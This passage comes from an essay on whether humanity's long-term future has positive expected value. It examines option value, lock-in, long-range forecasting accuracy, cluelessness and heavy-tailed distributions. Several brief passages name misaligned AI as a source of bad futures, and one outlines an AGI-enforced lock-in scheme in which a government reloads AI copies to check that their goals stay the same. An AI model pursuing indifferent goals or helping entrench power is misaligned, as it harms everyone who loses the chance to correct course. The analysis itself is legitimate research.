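We also have to choose a process of reflection. Some people would want to become much more intelligent and then spend millions of years in philosophical discussion. Others would want to keep most of their present intuitions and only learn more facts, such as how consciousness works. Neither choice is neutral. Someone who now thinks that nothing can outweigh torture might see a process that removed this conviction as corrupting them, while someone else might see it as correcting a bias.

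Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that the process will differ between people and that its results may depend on where each person starts. One person might end up with the total view and another with a trade-off ratio of 10. The first would value the same 100 lives at +250 and the second at −1,550, and learning more about those lives wouldn't bring their valuations closer.

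## Can later generations avoid the bad outcomes once they know more?

If we don't know how the future will turn out, or which ethical theory to judge it by, we could leave the decision to people who know more. Our descendants may learn whether settling space would do more good than harm, and hold back if it wouldn't. If humanity dies out, nobody will have that choice. So even someone who suspects that the future is bad on average might want humanity to survive for now.

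Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, illustrates a version of it with a forest that people can either preserve or turn into farmland. If they clear it now, they can't preserve it later. Suppose the farmland is worth 5, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 8, with equal probability. Clearing the forest now yields 5, and preserving it for good yields 4 on average. If people wait to find out, they can clear the forest if it is worth 0 and preserve it if it is worth 8, which yields 6.5 on average if the delay costs nothing. The gain of 1.5 over clearing it now comes entirely from learning the forest's value and acting on it.

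Burri applies similar reasoning to a single person in *The option value of life*, arguing that staying alive can be rational even when a bright future looks very unlikely. Bostrom applied it to humanity, writing that because we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill, whom Rozendal quotes, argued in 2014 that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our numbers.

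### What a perfect choice would be worth

The earlier distribution has a 30% chance of +10, a 20% chance of −20 and a mean of −1. Suppose our descendants would always find out in time if they were heading for the bad future, and would stop. A civilisation that stays on Earth contains so few beings by comparison that we can count stopping as zero. The −20 then becomes 0, and the mean rises to +3.

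In general, a perfect choice replaces V with whichever is larger, V or zero. The gain is

option value = mean of max(V, 0) − mean of V = mean of max(−V, 0)

This is the whole expected disvalue of the bad futures, or 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. No outcome is below zero after the replacement, so the mean can't be negative, however bad the worst futures would have been.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" narrowly, to mean the benefit that comes from future agents choosing not to settle space, or not to settle more of it. They point out that a perfect calculation of expected value would already include this benefit, but they discuss it separately because it is easy to overlook. Adding option value to an estimate that already assumes wise descendants would make this choice counts the same benefit twice.

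### What the choice requires

Leaving the decision to future agents helps only if they would decide better than we can now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe what this would take:

- **Values.** The agents' aims must be close enough to those we would hold after reflection.
- **Knowledge.** They must understand what settlement would be like, and reason well about it.
- **Willingness.** They must act on moral grounds, perhaps against strong economic incentives to expand.
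- **Coordination.** They must be able to stop every group that would expand anyway.

Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. If we care only about one thing and future agents care equally about three, they might produce more of that thing than we would, because they know so much more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to surpass us in knowledge, rationality and coordination, and in a considerable fraction of futures in values and unselfishness too. But to refrain from colonizing space, agents have to pass a threshold in every respect, and the thresholds may be high. If each of the four conditions held in half of the bad futures, independently of the others, all four would hold in only one in sixteen.

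Coordination may be the hardest part, because a single group can undo everyone else's restraint. If a hundred groups could each launch a settlement mission, and each independently had a 99% chance of abstaining, the chance that all would abstain would be only about 37%. Launching may also take little energy. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies we can reach.

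### Why the worst futures lack the option

Rozendal notes that an asset has high option value if we are unsure whether we will need it, if losing it is irreversible, and if we will be able to make a choice later using new information. Human civilisation meets the first two conditions fairly well. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, but nobody could decide to bring humanity back. Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest on the third condition. A future humanity would need both the power and the motivation to change course, and a humanity with both would seldom be heading for disaster, because the futures that worry people mostly come from great power without wisdom or coordination.

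Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection. Agents unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well. Most expected disvalue plausibly comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would make worse choices than we would. Sittler adds that those who suffer are less likely than others to be the ones who choose. If our descendants are selfish and profit from the suffering of powerless beings, we may not want them to have the choice.

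We can see how much this matters by splitting the 20% chance of a bad future in two. In 18% of all futures, indifferent agents are in charge and the result is −22. In another 2%, well-meaning agents are in charge and the result would be −2, because their mistakes are comparatively mild. The average bad future is still worth −20.

| Future | Probability | Nobody can choose | Everyone chooses rightly | Only well-run futures can choose |
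|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, with well-meaning agents | 2% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, with indifferent agents | 18% | −22 | 0 | −22 |
| Mean | | −1 | +3 | −0.96 |

The option is now worth 0.04 instead of 4. These figures are illustrative, and the result follows from how closely bad outcomes are linked to bad agents in the example.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example, also with invented numbers, that includes uncertainty about ethics. After reflection, we might accept either a view focused on preventing disvalue or a balanced view that also values creating good things. The future might belong either to indifferent agents or to good agents who share our reflected values. They assign a probability of 50% to each view and to each kind of agent.

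| View we would accept | Indifferent agents | Good agents, without the option | Good agents, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on disvalue | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 | +100 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, the option to stop raises the mean from −3.75 to −1.25. The mean would be +25 if indifferent agents could also be relied on to stop. For someone certain that good agents will be in charge, the option raises an already positive mean from +45 to +50. For someone certain that indifferent agents will be in charge, the mean is −52.5 with or without the option.

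Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations. With a 90% confidence interval for the value of the future from −0.9 to +0.9, in arbitrary units, they estimated option value at 0.07. Because the interval is centred on zero, they seem to have started from a future whose good and bad possibilities roughly balance. Avoiding every bad future would then be worth 0.25 if the value were spread evenly between −1 and +1, which gives the same interval, or about 0.22 if it followed a bell curve with that interval. The estimate therefore implies that our descendants would avoid roughly 30% of the expected disvalue, compared with 9% in the four-case example and 1% in the earlier table.

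Even this more generous figure would make the mean positive only for someone who otherwise put it between −0.07 and zero. The interval also barely constrains the most extreme futures. A 1% chance of a future worth −10, run by agents who would never stop, would fit within the roughly 5% of probability below −0.9 and would lower the mean by 0.1, more than the option adds.

### Could the option do harm?

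Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that option value in their narrow sense is very unlikely to be negative. It would be negative only if future altruists held back mainly in cases where we would have wanted them to go ahead. That could happen if they came to accept the asymmetric view, which gives happy lives no weight. Whether this would be a loss depends on whether we would have accepted the view ourselves.

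The wider power to end civilisation is more dangerous. Rozendal observes that a small group of dedicated altruists might use it to prevent a terrible future, but a small group of ambitious people could also use it to end a wonderful one. The option's gain of 0.04 in the first table would disappear if ambitious groups ended a little over 1% of the good futures.

Careful reflection doesn't guarantee a good decision either. One reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, which restates the objection, pointed out that thoughtful humans might still accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will above preventing harm. The reader found the option value argument most convincing when the person keeping the option is also the one who will use it, as in Burri's case, although even one person can become selfish or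 lose their ideals. Humanity as a whole may not choose as any particular person would. Long reflection is also little comfort if it is done by machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and they consider only what color the paperclips should be.

### What early lock-in would do

Knowing more may not help later generations avoid a bad outcome that is already locked in. Forethought borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. It may still be physically possible to change. In some of the central cases, the people in power could change course but never want to, so they have the ability in Rozendal's argument but not the motivation.

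In the past, rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Forethought describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could remove these sources of change. A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design their successors to agree with them.

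The chance to correct a mistake could pass before any of this technology is ready. A government that can secure its rule for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Settling space, like clearing the forest, could remove the option to change course later. The essay on option value quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that if settlement starts before people have reflected together, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Forethought also thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be easier to defend than to conquer. If so, nobody could force a distant group to stop what it was doing. To keep the option open, people must delay settlement as well as survive.

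MacAskill estimates in the same essay that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain it is, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The two-thirds that would remain is encouraging for the option-value argument, but some of it may depend on luck or conflict rather than on anyone's considered choice. If lock-in came before the relevant discoveries in half of the futures where well-meaning agents would have stopped, the option in the first table would be worth 0.02 instead of 0.04.

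Lock-in could also protect later generations' option to avoid bad outcomes. Forethought suggests that countries could use AGI to enforce treaties, if they could verify what each other's systems were built to do. A treaty against settling space before a joint decision would address the coordination problem by preventing any single group from going ahead alone. But whoever wrote the treaty would have to want the decision to stay open.

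### What a defender can still claim

Option value may still be positive, and it is larger for people whose uncertainty is mainly about ethics, provided they trust future agents to be altruistic. They might expect their descendants to be better at choosing between the total view and a suffering-focused one. Rozendal doubts that ethicists will settle such disagreements soon, but our descendants may have much longer to work on them and may not need to agree completely to rule out some very bad plans.

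Lukas Gloor, whom the same essay quotes, rejects the claim that option value makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone with only 1–20% credence in views that give great weight to creating happiness. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. He argues that some risk of astronomical suffering would remain to be reduced after a long period of reflection, and that new discoveries might show that failing to act is riskier than acting. If many people come to value creating happy lives after reflection, the future will also probably be better by that standard than it looks now, because those people will help to shape it.

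A defender can also still advise preserving options in general, without assuming that survival is enough to do so. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can guide themselves towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what it is. He suggests that such a society would have very low existential risk, allow many moral outlooks to flourish, and make major decisions reflectively. His ways of keeping options open include preventing autocracy after AGI, governing access to space, slowing explosive growth in AI capabilities, and making commitments explicitly temporary. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and become permanently dominant without fighting anyone.

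In the first table, if one percentage point of the futures with indifferent agents became able and willing to stop, the mean would rise by 0.01 × 22 = 0.22, more than five times the option's value of 0.04 when only well-meaning agents have it. The gain depends on finding measures that work on the people most likely to misuse power. For example, a temporary commitment keeps the future open only if the people it empowers can't use their term to make it permanent.

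## What should we believe if the far future cannot be forecast?

Any estimate of the mean of V includes forecasts about beings who may live thousands or millions of years from now. Nobody has checked a forecast over such a long period, but researchers have checked forecasts over up to 50 years, and their results give some idea of how quickly accuracy declines.

### The record of long-range forecasts

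The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. Each expert saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each was (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, suggests that Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his own data, because accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it.

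How fast accuracy falls depends on the subject. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts about things that rarely change, made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better on changes to national borders.

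Economists have had some success over similar periods. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, say that forecasting 30 years ahead is difficult but not impossible. They expect simple trend lines to dominate such forecasts, although they are sure that some trends will break. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a much larger test on 136 series of yearly data, such as inflation and economic growth in up to 18 countries. Most of the series went back about 150 years. They fitted six simple models to the first 48 years of each series. Each model gave a range that should have had a 68% chance of containing the average for the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out.

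Some models did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years, but none did well at 50. For steadier variables such as economic growth, half of one model's success rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years, and between 53% and 78% at 25 years.

Even a good result in this test has limited value for judging the sign of V. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 68% likely happen about 68% of the time, and one way to achieve this is to give very wide ranges. Lunsford and West found that their best-calibrated models sometimes had wider ranges than the others. If half of all civilisations turned out well, someone who always gave a 50% chance of a good future would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding what to do.

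There is also little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that people usually argue for or against long-range forecasting by listing a few forecasts that came true or failed badly. A proper experiment would test several methods on many forecasts and take at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many were vague or gave no probabilities. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

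*Axiological Cluelessness* nevertheless extrapolates from the forecasting record. The most accurate known forecasters' error scores are about twice as high a year before an event as just before it. If errors kept growing at a similar rate, even these forecasters' accuracy would fall to chance at a range of less than a century. The preprint also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends heavily on what people come to know. Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, since anyone who could state it now would already have it.

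That conclusion seems too strong. We can predict that researchers will probably find a cure and that patients will want it, even though we can't describe the cure before someone discovers it. Some predictions can even hold for a very long time. Tarsney's example is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will very likely still be there in a million years. But the value of the future depends on minds, institutions and technology, which change much faster.

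### What are direct estimates worth?

In 2022, five writers set out to criticise Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for reducing extinction risk, and then stated how confident they were that such work has positive expected value. One gave 85%, another 55% assuming classical utilitarianism is true, and a third 50%. A fourth gave 95% for preventing extinction by AI and 75% for preventing it by other causes. The fifth gave 30% for a hypothetical button that would lower the risk of extinction and change nothing else, but 75% for the work people actually do, mainly because work on AI alignment also lowers the risk of astronomical suffering.

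Many of the five had first studied the subject within the previous month, and all had agreed to argue the negative side before doing much research. Their answers therefore lean towards optimism despite their assignment. But neither a high credence that the mean is positive nor a high probability of a good future is enough to make the mean positive.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers had far more respondents. Of the 2,778 researchers, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but most were far from certain. Among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median chance of something like human extinction was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. A smaller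 survey of 59 people at one event in February 2026 found a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The questions differed, but who attended probably also explains some of the gap.

Neither survey measures the sign of V. Both treat extinction as one of the worst outcomes, but extinction is the zero point of V. Whether a researcher thinks extinction has a 25% chance or is impossible, they can believe that the mean of V is positive or negative. A better survey would ask how likely people think it is that the future will be worse than extinction, and how much worse.

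Critics of the 2023 survey also object that it treated AI researchers as experts on how AI will affect society. A similar objection applies to anyone who estimates the value of the far future. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody has had such feedback about V. The estimates are useful for showing how people weigh the arguments. The five critics worked together and still gave answers from 30% to 95%, so the arguments evidently leave a lot of room for judgement.

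### Does ignorance put the mean at zero?

If we know nothing about the far future, perhaps we should consider good and bad futures equally likely. *Axiological Cluelessness* relies on the principle of indifference, under which two possibilities get the same probability if we have no more reason to expect one than the other. The preprint argues that every possible good future has an equally plausible bad counterpart of the same size. These pairs cancel out, so the mean of V is zero. This result assumes complete ignorance about the future's value thousands of years from now and beyond, which the preprint calls strong axiological cluelessness.

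The preprint compares the far future to a fair coin toss to win or lose a billion dollars, which has an expected value of zero. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $10 is better, because its expected value is $8. Similarly, a modest project that probably helps people now could be better than one that protects an enormous future when we don't know whether that future would be good or bad.

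To find out how much this matters in practice, the preprint reworks estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked what it would cost to prevent human extinction through biological catastrophes, a risk known as biorisk. They considered spending $250 billion on health systems to cut this risk by 1% of its current level over the century. The cost of saving one year of life is

C / (N × L × R)

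where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of such catastrophes expected this century, L is the number of life-years each one would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10^16, which is ten billion people living for a million years. Their three models give six estimates of N in total, ranging from 0.0000016 to 0.02.

If the far future counts for nothing on average, L includes only the people alive now. With 8 billion people losing 50 years each, L falls to 4 × 10^11, which is 25,000 times smaller. The cost in the preprint then ranges from $32 to about $395,000 per life-year. Only one of the preprint's six estimates is below $100, roughly what the most effective global health charities spend to save a year of life. But if the probability that the future is good rather than bad is 50.1%, four of the six estimates fall below $100 again.

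These costs are too low. They follow from the formula only if the spending removes 99% of the risk, rather than the 1% assumed in the original estimates. The next table uses 1% throughout. It assumes that the 10^16 life-years will be either all good or all equally bad, and also counts the people alive now.

| Probability that the future is good | Mean life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe | Cost per life-year if N = 0.02 | Cost if N = 0.00008 | Cost if N = 0.0000016 |
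|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^16 | $0.13 | $31 | $1,600 |
| 66% | 3.2 × 10^15 | $0.39 | $98 | $4,900 |
| 51% | 2 × 10^14 | $6.20 | $1,600 | $78,000 |
| 50.1% | 2 × 10^13 | $61 | $15,000 | $770,000 |
| 50% | 4 × 10^11 | $3,100 | $780,000 | $39 million |

Four of the six estimates fall below $100 only if the probability of a good future is at least about 66%. That threshold rises to about 81% if the possible values are spread evenly between all bad and all good, as in the preprint's model. So with 10^16 life-years at stake, preventing biorisk is a better use of money than the best health charities only if we are fairly optimistic about the future or N is near the top of its range.

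The threshold depends heavily on the size of the future. With 10^24 life-years at stake, a probability of about 50.0000002% would be enough. The preprint similarly calculates how likely a good future must be for the mean to reach 10^14. The required probability is just over 50% if 10^18 people will live, and 100% if only 10^14 will. If the future population is only 30 billion, as some forecasts of falling birth rates imply, the mean would fall short even if a good future were certain.

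### Two ways to read a threshold near 50%

Now compare two people who agree that 10^16 life-years are at stake. One gives a good future a 51% chance and the other gives it 49%. Their means are

0.51 × 10^16 − 0.49 × 10^16 = +2 × 10^14

0.49 × 10^16 − 0.51 × 10^16 = −2 × 10^14

The first should think that preventing extinction is extremely valuable, and the second that it is extremely harmful. Even after adding the benefit to people alive now, anyone whose probability is below 49.998% would have to conclude that prevention does harm.

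An optimist can take this to mean that slight evidence is enough. The future is so large that if it is even a little more likely to be good than bad, its expected value could be large and positive. Several considerations could provide that evidence, such as the rarity of people who want to cause harm.

A sceptic can reply that these calculations have no stable answer. Nobody can tell by reflection whether their credence should be 49% or 51%, and the same person might give either number on different days. The mean would then change by 4 × 10^14 life-years without any change in the evidence. (The mean is still well defined for each probability, so this is a different problem from a distribution that has no mean.) We have no trials of the far future to observe, and even with a coin it takes about 10,000 tosses to distinguish a 51% chance of heads from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence.

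The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they differ on whether a credence that precise can be informative. An optimist might say that a credence needn't be a measurement, because it summarises the reasons we have, and we must act on those even when they are weak. That is sensible if someone has compared the reasons on each side and found one side stronger, but less convincing if they chose 51% because they felt mildly hopeful.

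### Does every good future have a bad counterpart?

The symmetry argument works well for some kinds of ignorance. Greaves, whose work the preprint cites, distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. If you help a stranger across the road, you may delay a driver by a few seconds. That may change when the driver's next child is conceived, and so which child is born, and that child may have a descendant who becomes a tyrant. But not helping the stranger could have led to a tyrant just as easily. This is simple cluelessness, and it seems reasonable to let the unforeseeable effects cancel out.

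In cases of complex cluelessness, we have reasons for and against an action but can't tell how they balance. Saving children's lives in a poor country, for example, may affect population growth, the economy and the number of animals that people eat. Some of these effects could be good and others bad, and we can't assume that they cancel out.

The value of the far future seems to be a case of complex cluelessness. For any happy civilisation, we can describe a miserable one of the same size by replacing each good experience with an equally intense bad one, but the two needn't be equally likely. The argument from intentions suggests that the happy one is more likely, but happiness may also be harder to bring about than misery. Because our evidence bears differently on the two, the principle of indifference doesn't apply as it does to the delayed driver.

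The preprint considers an objection of this kind, that human lives are rarely bad on balance and that something in our biology may prevent them from being so. It replies with familiar reasons for pessimism, such as the suffering of wild animals, and adds that optimism may lead people to underestimate the risk of astronomical suffering. Someone who accepts these reasons has evidence about the far future, and so isn't completely ignorant about it. They may still be very uncertain, but that uncertainty is no reason to put the mean at exactly zero.

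The answer we get from indifference can also depend on what we are indifferent about. Suppose we know nothing about the proportion of future lives that will be good, and spread our probability evenly from 0% to 100%. If every good life is worth +1 and every bad life −1, the mean value of a life is zero. But if we think suffering deserves three times the weight of happiness, the mean is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. It would be zero again if we were indifferent about the future's value instead of its mix of lives, but then a future with mostly good lives would have to be more likely than one with mostly bad lives. Knowing nothing about the future gives us no reason to prefer either kind of indifference.

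Tarsney makes a related objection to putting the mean very near zero. The expected good and the expected bad in the future are both enormous, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were almost exactly equal. This is a good objection, but it provides no evidence about which is larger.

### Do we need a precise probability?

If the evidence doesn't justify 51%, 49% or exactly 50%, perhaps we shouldn't use a single probability. Some philosophers represent this uncertainty with imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probabilities the evidence allows. For example, someone might allow any probability of a good future between 30% and 70%. With 10^16 life-years at stake, the expected value then ranges from −4 × 10^15 to +4 × 10^15.

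On the usual rule, one option is better than another only if it is better under every probability in the set. Survival is then neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Slight evidence is no longer enough to settle the comparison. If a discovery raised every probability by one point, the range would move from 30–70% to 31–71%, and the expected value would still be negative under some probabilities and positive under others. We could call it positive only if the evidence brought the whole range above 50%.

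One reply from defenders of precise probabilities uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, adapted here to the future. One bet pays $15 if the future is good and costs $10 if it is bad, while a second pays $15 if it is bad and costs $10 if it is good. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But someone whose probability of a good future is a range of 30–70% may turn down the first bet because it loses money on average at 30%, then turn down the second because it loses money on average at 70%, and so give up a certain gain. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of the bets. The usual answer is that people who know both bets are coming can treat them as a package, but then whether a bet is acceptable depends on what else is on offer.

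Another reply is that a government must decide whether to spend the $250 billion, and a best guess gives it a way to decide. But it can decide for a different reason, such as the benefit to people alive now, without claiming to know the sign of V. A best guess may also hide the difficulty, because it can depend on weights that are as hard to justify as the original probability. If we give equal weight to all the probabilities between 30% and 70%, we get an average of 50% and a mean of zero. If we give slightly more weight to the higher ones, we might get 51% and a mean of +2 × 10^14.

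A precise probability has the advantage that every piece of evidence affects our estimate, whereas with a wide range, years of careful research might not change what we should do. But the same research might shift the mean of a precise estimate by trillions of life-years, even if it provides very little evidence. Which problem is worse depends partly on how much we trust our ability to weigh the evidence.

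### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a wide range of probabilities covers only the futures we can describe. A sensible forecaster in the 1600s would probably have expected technology to stay much as it had been, and could hardly have foreseen machines that run on fossil fuels. People today may be missing something just as important.

We haven't thought of some possible outcomes at all, and we can describe others only vaguely. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that this unawareness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone. DiGiovanni concluded that our estimates of expected value should be so imprecise that we often can't say whether one strategy is better than another.

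A small model shows how unawareness might affect confidence. Suppose that everything we know points to a positive mean, but there are some important considerations that we have yet to discover, and each has a 10% chance of reversing the verdict. If there are 5 of them, the chance that today's verdict will survive is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.1)^5 = 66%

If there are 20, it falls to about 50.6%. In this model, unawareness brings an optimist's confidence closer to 50% but never below it.

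This helps a defender of best guesses, because 50.6% may be enough if the future is large. DiGiovanni would probably reply that the model assumes things we can't know, since we can't count the considerations we are missing and have no grounds for saying that each has a 10% chance of changing the answer. If undiscovered considerations tend to favour pessimism, or to show that the worst futures are larger than we thought, the true figure could be below 50%. DiGiovanni doubts that we are entitled to assume that unknown considerations cancel out like the effects of delaying a driver.

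### How quickly does present evidence fade?

Tarsney's model can help show how far into the future present evidence could still be useful. Tarsney considers an action today that puts the world into some lasting state, such as having an intelligent civilisation. Each year, some event cancels the action's effect with probability r. A civilisation that we saved might be destroyed later, or another might have arisen in its place if we had not saved it. The chance that the action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

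| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Tarsney uses this to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health gives people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk instead raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, which Tarsney considers a very cautious estimate. If our descendants settle space, reducing risk does more good when r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year. If they stay in the solar system, it does more good only when r is below about 1 in 80 million per year.

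Tarsney doesn't know what r is, and this uncertainty favours the long term. If r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the average chance that the effect remains after 10,000 years is still about 50%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Tarsney calculates that reducing risk would be about 47 times as good as the health programme if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling space and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than 1 in a million. That advantage depends on space being settled and r being that low, which together have a probability of one in a million.

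These results assume that a surviving civilisation is good. Tarsney also raises the possibility that civilisation could last for a very long time while its quality keeps changing, as good institutions and moral norms give way to bad ones and back again. We can apply the same idea of fading to this case. Suppose that a civilisation is worth +1 in a good year and −1 in a bad one, and that it switches from good to bad, or from bad to good, about once every thousand years. If we are 90% confident that it will start out good, the probability that it is good after t years is

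0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−2t/1,000)

The probability that a year is good is about 65% after 500 years, 55% after 1,000 and 50.002% after 5,000. The expected values of all the years add up to +400, however long the civilisation lasts. Even in a future of a billion years, our confidence about the start adds only as much expected value as 400 good years.

The result changes if one kind of switch is even slightly more likely than the other. Suppose a bad period is 10% more likely to end at any given time than a good one. The civilisation will then be good about 52.4% of the time in the long run, and a billion years of it will be worth about +48 million. If good periods are 10% more likely to end, it will be worth about −48 million. Whether things are going well today makes almost no difference to either figure. It would be much more useful to know whether societies recover from bad institutions and values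 more easily than they lose good ones. History offers some evidence about this, but the record is short.

Lock-in would make present evidence a much better guide to the far future. If the switching stopped for good after 500 years, the 65% chance of being in a good state would last for the rest of the billion years, and the future's expected value would be about +294 million. But the people who locked things in might not be typical of their time. If a ruthless minority were more likely than others to cause lock-in, a civilisation that was good 65% of the time could still become permanently bad more often than not.

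## Does the distribution have a mean, and is a positive mean enough?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the distribution of V has a mean. A distribution can lack a mean even if all of its possible values are finite, because its tails may be so heavy that the sum of values times probabilities does not converge. Wilkinson argues that the value of the future may have such a distribution. If so, its expected value is undefined, and therefore not positive, negative or zero.

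### Two games without an average

In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the outcome is worth 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even.

| Toss on which heads first comes | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
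| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

Adding up the last column in this order gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches 0.69. If we reorder the same terms so that two negative ones follow each positive one, the sum approaches 0.35. With four negative terms after each positive one it approaches zero, and with five it approaches −0.11. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so we can get any total by choosing the order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

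Hajek and Nover's *Complex Expectations* discusses a result by Terrence Fine that makes the problem look worse. The standard axioms of decision theory allow us to assign any finite value to the Pasadena game and, independently, any finite value to the Altadena game, which adds a bonus to every Pasadena outcome. Someone could therefore obey all the axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game, even though it pays less in every outcome.

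The Cauchy distribution has the same problem without any coin tosses. Its probability density at value v is

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²))

This distribution is a single hump, symmetrical around zero, but it has no mean. The values between 0 and M contribute ln(1 + M²)/(2π) to the sum, which grows without limit as M increases, and the negative values contribute just as much with a minus sign. The average therefore depends on where we cut off each side. If we cut both sides off at the same distance, it is zero. If we follow the good side twice as far as the bad side, it approaches +0.22, and if we do the reverse, it approaches −0.22. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, because the average of a million draws is as spread out as a single draw.

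### Clusters of life

One could argue that every conceivable game, including these, has some chance of being played one day. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, since we may know that nobody will ever play these games, perhaps because they would break a law of physics. His main argument uses a model of the distant future.

Consider a time so remote that we have almost no evidence about what happens after it, whether that is a thousand or a billion years from now. Any life that survives until then may be spread across separate clusters, for example in different galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the clusters will eventually be so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Each cluster has a constant chance per year of dying out and a constant chance of founding a new one. The total amount of value, good or bad, is proportional to the number of cluster-years,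 the sum of all the clusters' lifetimes. In the simplest version, the average cluster-year is as likely to be good as to be equally bad.

Suppose each cluster lasts about a million years on average and founds new ones at a rate of about one per million years. Starting from a single cluster, all life will eventually die out, and the chance that any is left after a billion years is 1 in 1,001. But if any is left, there will be 1,001 clusters on average. These two figures cancel out, so the expected number of clusters stays at one, and every million years adds a million expected cluster-years. The expected total is infinite, although the actual total is certain to be finite. Thorstad's Simple Model has only one cluster, so a constant risk of extinction keeps the expected total finite.

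Because the clusters could be good or bad, the infinite total appears on both sides of zero, and V has no mean.

This result is sensitive to the rates. If clusters die out faster than they reproduce, the expected number of cluster-years is finite and equals 1 divided by the difference between the yearly rates. If they reproduce faster, life may last forever, and Wilkinson sets infinite values aside. So if the rates are known, the model produces finite values without a mean only when the two are equal, which seems unlikely. Uncertainty about the rates can also make the mean infinite. For example, if the death rate exceeds the reproduction rate by some amount between zero and one in a million, with each amount equally likely, the expected number of cluster-years is infinite.

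### The Aquila game

The exact distribution in the cluster model is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game. Its density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. When v is large, b hardly matters and v × p(v) is close to a/√v. The values between 1 and M therefore contribute about

2a(√M − 1)

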